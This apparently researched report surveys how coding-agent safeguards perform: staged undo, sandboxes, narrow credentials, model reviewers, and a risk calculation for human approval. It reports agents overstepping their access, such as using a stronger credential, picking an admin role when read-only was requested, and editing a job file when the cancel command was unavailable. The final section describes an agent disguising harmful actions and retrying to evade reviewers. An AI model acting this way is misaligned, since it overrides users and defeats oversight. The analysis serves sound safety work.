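Undo can't reverse an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a sensitive file. By default, the agent works freely inside the project. When a command tries to open something elsewhere, such as a login key, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user which file is involved and whether the command is reading or writing. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can turn an answer into a lasting rule for that file or folder, and the rule applies to every command.

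Zhong and colleagues tested the design on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a linter (a program that checks code for mistakes) deleted source files. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, when a deployment script deleted the source folder, the agent noted the deletion but treated it as normal.

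Those changes were still only staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the test involved no people and can't show how many would have. There is some indirect evidence that people look harder at one large decision than at many small ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and nobody has measured how well people review a long list of staged changes.

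The projects in the test had at most 41 lines of code, which made the damage easy to spot. Wu and colleagues also ran YoloFS on their own 102 tasks with hidden damage, using a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The agent reversed something in 66 runs. Of the 36 runs where it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. Harm occurred in 35.3% of all tasks, compared with 71.6% when the same model ran without a safeguard. This is a large improvement, but it depends on the agent recognising its own mistakes.

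Staging also reduced prompts on ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 single operations, such as copying or deleting a file:

| | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Prompts per task inside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

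Most of the reduction in prompts came from work inside the project, where YoloFS doesn't need to prompt the user. Codex needed equally few prompts, but only because it let the agent change project files directly, with no staged copy to return to. The test program also chose "don't ask again" wherever it could, so the figures don't predict how many prompts a long session would produce.

### What staging can't take back

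YoloFS covers files on one computer. It can't hold back an email, a payment or a change to a database on another company's server.

Leaked secrets are the other main exception. Wu and colleagues also ran YoloFS on SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks whose dangers include leaks and network transfers as well as damaged files. Harm occurred in 21.2% of the tasks, about the same as the 19.7% without any safeguard. They point out that nobody can recall a credential after it has left the computer. Another likely reason is that projects often contain passwords, and by default YoloFS lets commands read files inside the project without asking.

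Some irreversible actions can be cancelled if the system waits before carrying them out. Railway waits 48 hours before a deletion, and a company could hold its agent's outgoing email for an hour. A delay only helps if someone reviews the action during it, and it doesn't suit urgent messages.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox limits which files a command can reach and often cuts off its network access. Of the products that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor used a sandbox by default; Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot offered one that users had to turn on; and OpenCode had none.

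The limits that make a sandbox safe also hinder legitimate work. Installing a package requires network access, and many programs read settings stored outside the project. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Some common sandboxing tools also fix their limits at the start, so the user has to predict what the agent will need or restart it later.

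In the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Codex tried each command in its sandbox, hit a restriction and made its usual request to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not its effects, so the user faced the same uninformative question that the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues counted these cases as "asked user" instead of successes.

Files inside the sandbox remain exposed, and a password the agent needs for its work can leak if there is any way for data to leave the sandbox. Codex also has a model reviewer, but Wu and colleagues note that in its default sandbox, the reviewer checks only requests that go beyond the workspace. It would therefore not have checked the actions behind most of the harms in their tests.

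Credentials can confine an agent on systems that a sandbox doesn't cover. The usual principle, least privilege, is to give a program only the access its task requires. For the customer database, the company could create an account that can read customer records, correct addresses and mark customers as inactive, but can't delete them. The database would then reject a deletion whether the agent tried it through `delete_customer` or the shell. At PocketOS, a token that could manage only web domains would have prevented the nine-second deletion.

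Such limits need upkeep, and they fail if the agent can find a more powerful credential, as it did at PocketOS. An agent also shouldn't set them. Inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control.

A narrow credential can't block a wrong action without also blocking right actions of the same kind. If the job includes removing duplicate customers, the agent needs permission to delete customers, and that permission also lets it delete the wrong ones. The company can avoid some of this by having the agent mark customer accounts as inactive and leaving deletion to a person. But marking the wrong account inactive can still cause problems, such as locking the customer out.

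### A model in the reviewer's place

Newer versions of Claude Code start with the model reviewer switched on, on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic calls this setting auto mode. A project's own settings files can't switch it on, so a downloaded project can't choose its reviewer.

Anthropic describes three routes that a tool call can take:

1. Tools that only read, and calls that match the user's own narrow "allow" rules, run at once.
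2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the model reviewer.

Broad "allow" rules, such as one that permits any Python command, don't apply in this mode because they would let the most dangerous calls skip the reviewer.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass this stage and run. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way, not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

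The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results, where an attacker's instructions usually arrive. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attack.

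Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results, it can't tell whether an agent that proposes to cancel job `abc123` found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injected text. It also found that the reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it saw this material. Hiding the user's messages too reduced misses further, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

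### How often the model reviewer is wrong

In Anthropic's first test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the second stage made the reviewer tolerable to use, but also let more of the overreaching actions through.

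In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had approved it. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

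Newer figures for model reviewers look better. For Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, a research firm hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the model reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This comes closer to a measured fatigue curve than the studies of agent approval described earlier, although each tester saw only one dangerous command.

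The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic has a stake in the result. A clearly dangerous command is also easier for a model to judge than overreach that looks like sensible problem-solving. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain entirely.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

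Two outside companies tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about each project. Trajectory Labs attempted 720 prompt injections, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without the reviewer, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. A model reviewer had a clearer effect in Codex, where it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. Anthropic commissioned this test, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would "like to see more independent confirmation".

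Independent tests of a different danger gave far worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that left the exact target or scope unclear, such as asking an agent to cancel old jobs when some of them belonged to other people. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reused the requests with newer models. The table compares the results for Claude Code's reviewer:

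| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, overreach from real sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, unclear requests | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |
| Yang and colleagues, unclear requests | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

On the same unclear requests, Codex's reviewer missed 93% of unauthorised actions, and the reviewer in Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, missed 80%. None of the three reviewers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

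Ji and colleagues stress that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also found that file edits inside the project, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something, never reach the reviewer. When the usual command for cancelling a job wasn't available, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs. With these edits included, 81% of the unauthorised actions went through.

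Yang and colleagues show that most misses came from missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one case, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted, and the answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer could not have known that this was wrong.

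The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated whose files, in which environment, the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's reviewer went from missing 67% to missing 8%, and its wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. Misses fell to 20–26% in Codex and 20% in Qwen Code. (The starting figure is 67% here and 54% in the table because the researchers had the reviewer decide again. Three passes over the same 24 actions gave 13, 10 and 16 misses, so a model reviewer isn't deterministic even when nothing else changes.)

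The sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with it, none proposed an unauthorised action. The researchers took the sentence from the answer key, so this is the best result such a sentence could produce.

Replacing Claude Code's reviewer with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, cut the misses from 10 of 24 to 1 but raised wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions from 23 to 134. Opus 5.5 had refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the fall in misses does not show that Opus 5.5 was a better reviewer.

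A reviewer that knows the limits may still need the tool results that Anthropic withholds. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Yang and colleagues ran a common test procedure with nine models, in which reviewers that knew the limits missed 60% of unauthorised cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. The tests included no attacks on the reviewer, so they don't show how much access to the results would reduce safety. Fixed code could look up the owner and give the reviewer only that fact, which would leave an attacker little room to insert instructions. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by giving its reviewer the state of the repository before commands that could discard unsaved work.

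### Showing the reviewer what a command did

Stating the limits doesn't help when a command hides what it will do. Caper, the October 2026 design by Wu and colleagues, addresses this by trying each command in a container and reporting the effects to a model reviewer. The report lists the files that changed, the passwords the command read and the connections it attempted. When the reviewer blocks a command, Caper gives the agent the reason.

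In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database by running `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command because of the lost data. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

Caper had a low rate of harm on tasks with hidden damage and the lowest rate on SABER, where agents caused harm in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% for the best of six other systems and 19.7% with no approval. But agents safely completed fewer of the SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%).

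In the fairest comparison, Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer, and both versions used the same models. On SABER, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with the built-in reviewer and 10.0% with Caper. On the tasks with hidden damage, the rates were 62.7% and 6.9%. Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to review actions, so the built-in reviewer's figures reflect Anthropic's method but not Anthropic's own reviewing model.

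On the tasks with hidden damage, a reviewer that received only the command and the report allowed harm in 1.0% of cases, compared with 7.8% when it also received the whole conversation. This fits Anthropic's finding that a shorter record can improve decisions, but the reviewer would still need the user's request to judge whether a deletion was wanted. The report's benefit also depends on how capable the reviewing model is. With a weaker model, the report cut wrongful blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

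Caper covers only shell commands. An attacker could write a script that does no harm on its first run or when it detects the container, and neither set of tasks included such an attack.

### Separating the proposer, the reviewer and the executor

These measures can also work together. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tested models on live databases, each running on two servers with traffic from simulated users. Acting alone, the models caused 13 measured harms. In all five attempts at one task, Claude Fable 5.2 broke an unstated rule against restarting the database, and three of those attempts disrupted the live main server. Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, which speed up searches, because they looked unused on the main server, but the second server depended on them.

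PostgresAI proposes dividing the work of changing a database between two models and a fixed program. The first model, the Analyst, drafts a change. The program, called the Actor, rehearses each step on a copy of the database. The second model, the Auditor, reviews the evidence from the rehearsal and approves the change, rejects it or sends it back. Only the Actor can write to the live database, and it applies only approved steps.

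This process blocked 12 of the 13 harms and approved 377 of the 378 other changes when PostgresAI tested it on the models' earlier changes. The company sells database tools, including software for copying databases, and its chief executive wrote the article. PostgresAI acknowledges that the test was retrospective and used cases it had already studied. With only 13 harms, a true success rate of 70% could also produce this result. Some of the 378 other changes were "unclassified", so not all of them were known to be safe.

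The design still shows how different checks can catch different problems. The rehearsal stopped broken queries and stalled servers without any model's help. The Auditor was meant to catch subtler problems, but how well it did so depended on the model. GLM-5.3 approved a risky change because the change had run quickly on a small table, while Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked almost everything. A rehearsal also can't reveal a mistake about what the company wants. For example, deleting 412 old accounts would run smoothly on the copy even if the company wanted to keep the 30 with unpaid invoices.

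### Compared with a careful person

Anthropic says its model reviewer is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who check each action carefully, because a classifier that sometimes errs replaces their own judgment. It also says the classifier can't simply replace a careful human reviewer on high-stakes infrastructure.

Few users seem to review that carefully. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People do better when they know their job is to judge the actions. Reviewers in the four-interface study refused 76% of harmful proposals with the best display, and Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when asked about every action. The model reviewer caught more, 83%, in Anthropic's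 first test, but the tests covered different actions, and some of Yan's participants may have wanted the actions they allowed.

A careful user knows what they meant by a request, an advantage that a better model wouldn't remove. For example, a user who asked an agent to delete old experiment files knows whether the request covered a colleague's files. A reviewer would have needed this kind of knowledge to judge 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions in Yang and colleagues' study. Someone paid only to click through the prompts would also have lacked it.

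Adding an inattentive person after the model reviewer would catch few additional dangerous commands. In Anthropic's study, the model missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of them. Together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the model alone. The commands the model missed were also harder for people, who refused 5% of them but 15% of those it caught.

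Human review is therefore most useful for the few actions where a mistake would do serious harm and the user has information the model lacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In Claude Code, a user's fixed "ask" rules apply before the model reviewer, so the company with the customer database could require a person's approval for `delete_customer` and leave postcode changes to the model reviewer.

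## How much risk is left after approval: a worked calculation

A company that keeps human approval for its agent's riskier actions can estimate how many harmful ones will still run. It needs four numbers:

- *N*, the number of write actions the agent proposes
- *h*, the share of those actions that are harmful
- *c*, the coverage, or the share of harmful actions that the approval layer holds for a person
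- *m*, the unsafe approval rate, or the share of held harmful actions that the reviewer approves (written *u* earlier)

The expected number of harmful actions that run is then

*N* × *h* × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*].

*N* × *h* is the number of harmful actions the agent proposes. The first term in the brackets is the share that runs without a prompt, and the second is the share that a reviewer sees and approves. The layer and the reviewer stop the rest, which is *c* × (1 − *m*).

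### One thousand writes

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes to the customer database, and 1% of them, or ten, are harmful. Yan's test of a model that labels tools suggests a coverage of 86%, because the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. At that coverage, 1.4 of the ten harmful changes run without a prompt, and the reviewer sees the other 8.6. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved 55.0% of harmful proposals with a short description and 24.2% with the ledger, the best display tested. With the short description, the reviewer approves 4.7 of the 8.6, so about 6.1 harmful changes run in total.

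The table also includes a perfect reviewer and the paid testers from Anthropic's August 2026 test, who approved 86.4% of the clearly dangerous commands.

| Reviewer | Unsafe approval rate | Harmful actions that run, 86% coverage | Harmful actions that run, full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 86.4% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Short description | 55.0% | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
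| Perfect reviewer | 0% | 1.4 | 0 |

Coverage and attention multiply, so improving one helps more when the other is high. Full coverage stops one more harmful action with the ledger, but only 0.2 more with the paid testers. A company whose reviewers approve nearly everything therefore gains little from writing more rules.

These figures are averages. If each decision is independent, the chance of stopping all ten harmful actions with the ledger and full coverage is only about 6%.

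The inputs are rough, and the 1% is an assumption. Even with complete records, people at a company might struggle to agree on the true figure. Turan had a language model judge 125 coding actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer rated 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Turan chose mostly hard cases, so ordinary work would probably cause less disagreement. If the true share is 0.1% or 10%, the number of harmful actions that run falls or rises tenfold, but the proportion stopped stays the same as long as *c* and *m* do.

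These figures may not apply to ordinary work. The 86% is a share of tools, not of harmful actions, and the unsafe approval rates come from a different study, where harmful requests were far more common than in ordinary work. People tend to miss harmful requests more often when they are rare, so the ledger's figure of 3.5 is probably too low.

Published simulations can be far more optimistic about human reviewers. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) model a layer that can run a tool call directly, check it automatically, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. They assume that human approval leaves only 4% of failures, and they state clearly that their figures are assumed rather than measured. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved 6 to 14 times that share of harmful proposals.

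### The cost of asking

Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. The next table uses the refusal rates and median decision times from the four-interface study to compare reviewing every write with reviewing only 100 writes selected by fixed rules. The comparison assumes that those 100 include 86% of the harmful writes.

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions refused | Review time |
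|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 writes, short description | 5.5 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| All 1,000 writes, ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 9.2 hours |
| 100 writes, short description | 6.1 | 8 | 27 minutes |
| 100 writes, ledger | 3.5 | 13 | 55 minutes |

Careful review of 100 well-chosen writes does better on all three measures than quick review of all 1,000. Compared with careful review of all 1,000, it lets about one more harmful action run but saves more than eight hours. Both comparisons depend on having rules that can pick out the right 100, and nobody has shown that such rules work at a real company.

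When the reviewer sees every write, they stop about three more harmful actions with the ledger than with the short description, but also refuse 58 more harmless ones. Ignoring review time, the ledger is worth using if a harmful action is at least 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That is probably true of losing a customer's records but not of a wrong postcode.

Turan's own weights are steeper, at 50 for letting a catastrophic action run, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 1 for a needless prompt. If the reviewer never errs, asking about almost everything gives the lowest weighted error score. The best policy changes when the simulated reviewer tires. If the reviewer stays fully alert for 10 requests, the safest setting sends 64% of actions for review and still lets 56% of the dangerous ones through. If the reviewer stays fully alert for 50, the safest setting sends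 72% for review and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through.

### Reviewer time as a limit on scale

The median decision with the ledger takes 33 seconds. At that rate, one person can judge about 108 requests an hour without a break. The true figure is probably lower, because a few slow decisions would raise the average above the median.

Agents can produce more requests than that. In the coding sessions analysed for *TraceLab* (2026), the average tool call took 16.8 seconds. An agent making such calls back to back would make about 214 an hour, though real agents also spend time generating text between calls. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 28.5 million tool calls by agents on GitHub, 37% of calls used the shell. If the layer held every shell call, the agent would produce about 80 requests an hour, which would take the reviewer 44 minutes. One careful person can therefore cover roughly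 one busy agent, or could cover several with narrower rules.

The reviewer can't plan to be busy for the whole hour, because requests arrive unevenly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the mathematics of queues to people who check AI output. If requests arrive at random and review times vary about as much as their average, a simple case of their formula gives the average wait:

wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × average review time,

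where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up. At 100 requests an hour, *ρ* is 0.92 and each request waits about 6.6 minutes. At 105 an hour, the wait is about 17 minutes. Beyond 108, the queue keeps growing.

Bartolucci and Vivo also derive that a reviewer who wants to save time should respond to a growing queue by checking fewer of the low-risk items and spending less time on the rest. In their model, more review time lowers the chance of missing an error, but only down to a minimum above zero. If real reviewers behave this way, *m* depends on the number of requests, and adding a second agent makes the review of the first one worse.

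Large teams of agents make full review impractical. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the company's system can run up to 300 agents at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls in a single task. Reviewing 4,000 calls at 33 seconds each would take 37 hours. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, 32 of the 4,000 calls would be irreversible, and reviewing only those would take 18 minutes, which is feasible if code can identify them.

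People supervise agents less closely on complex tasks. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One possible reason it gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. All three options take time or money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper and human checking doesn't, companies will face pressure to deploy agents without the checks.

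The amount of review needed is also hard to predict from an agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%.

When an agent can redo its work, a person could check several steps at once. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates the best times to check by weighing the time a check takes against the expected time to find an error later and redo every step after it. In a study with 48 people, checks scheduled this way cut the total time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. The method assumes that the agent can go back and repeat the wrong steps, so it suits correcting a batch of postcodes but not sending a batch of emails.

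### When one of the ten is a disaster

Counting harmful actions treats them all as equally bad. Suppose nine of the ten each enter a wrong postcode, which costs $100 to fix, and the tenth costs $100,000 because it deletes the customer table, which has no backup. A layer that stops the nine postcode errors but misses the deletion lets only one harmful action run and costs the company $100,000, while a layer that stops only the deletion lets nine run and costs $900.

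To account for this, the company can multiply the chance that each harmful action runs by the damage it would do, then add the results. With the ledger and 86% coverage, each action has a 35% chance of running, so the expected loss is about $35,100. The deletion accounts for all but about $300. The company would therefore learn more from measuring coverage and unsafe approvals for deletions than from averaging them over all writes.

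Published models multiply probability by severity. *R-BED* (2026) multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that it leads to harm and the expected severity, and warns that the result is not a validated forecast of losses. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula that banks use for bad loans, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but don't write on its behalf, and their numbers are illustrative.

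Nagaraj and Lee prove that detecting and undoing mistakes cannot replace preventing them when the harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. An approval layer intercepts the actions it covers, so the result applies to monitoring after the fact and to actions the layer misses. They also point out that agents built on the same model can fail together. If a hundred agents each have a 1% chance per day of making a certain mistake, they could make one mistake on a typical day, or none for 99 days and a hundred on the next. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, reviewers would face all hundred requests at once.

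In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, 14.8% of tasks had at least one serious failure when the layer used only each call's probability of failure. When it also used the call's consequences and whether anyone could reverse the action, the figure was 7.0% with the same amount of computing. A layer limited to automatic checks did no better than the first one, at 15.5%. These results depend on the assumed 4% for human approval, so they are better evidence that ranking actions by consequence helps than of how much it helps.

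Recovery reduces the damage only if someone notices the harm in time. Among public reports that recorded when users noticed the harm, Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed at once in 83% and only later in 10%. In another 8%, mostly silent thefts of credentials, the victim never knew. If a company overwrites its backup every week, it can't use that backup to restore data when someone discovers the deletion a month later.

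Hidden effects raise the unsafe approval rate. If the prompt doesn't show what a harmful command will do, the reviewer will probably approve it about as often as a harmless one. With the ledger, reviewers approved harmless commands 85.8% of the time. If a quarter of the harmful requests had hidden effects, *m* would rise from 24% to about 40%, and 4.8 of the ten harmful actions would run instead of 3.5.

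### An agent that tries to look harmless

The calculation so far treats harmful actions as accidents that the layer and the reviewer catch at fixed rates. An agent trying to get a harmful action through can choose one that they are likely to miss. If every harmful request looked as ordinary as a harmless one, reviewers would approve 85.8% of them with the ledger and 91.7% with the short description. At 86% coverage, 8.8 of the ten harmful actions would run with the ledger and 9.3 with the short description, so the ledger would lose most of its advantage. It might still expose some disguises, since its statements come from a record that the agent doesn't write. If the agent also knows which tools the rules miss, it can use those and avoid the reviewer altogether.

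An agent can also try again after a refusal. If each attempt has a 35% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72% in three attempts and 88% in five. The chance would be lower if the reviewer noticed the pattern, and higher if the agent learned from each refusal.

This problem arises in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), which models the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The paper represents such an incident as a chain of five events, each with a probability given the earlier ones, much as engineers analyse accidents at nuclear plants. But it notes that the failures come from the agent pursuing its goal, not from parts breaking at random, so it points to methods that estimate what a strategic opponent would do.

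Planted test requests have the same weakness, because they measure only how often reviewers approve the harmful requests that the company thought of. A better test would let people or another model search for harmful requests that reviewers approve. Even then, the result would apply only to opponents about as capable as the testers. A hard limit, such as Brooker's rule that refunds can't exceed the original price, is more reliable because it caps the loss even if the reviewer approves every request.
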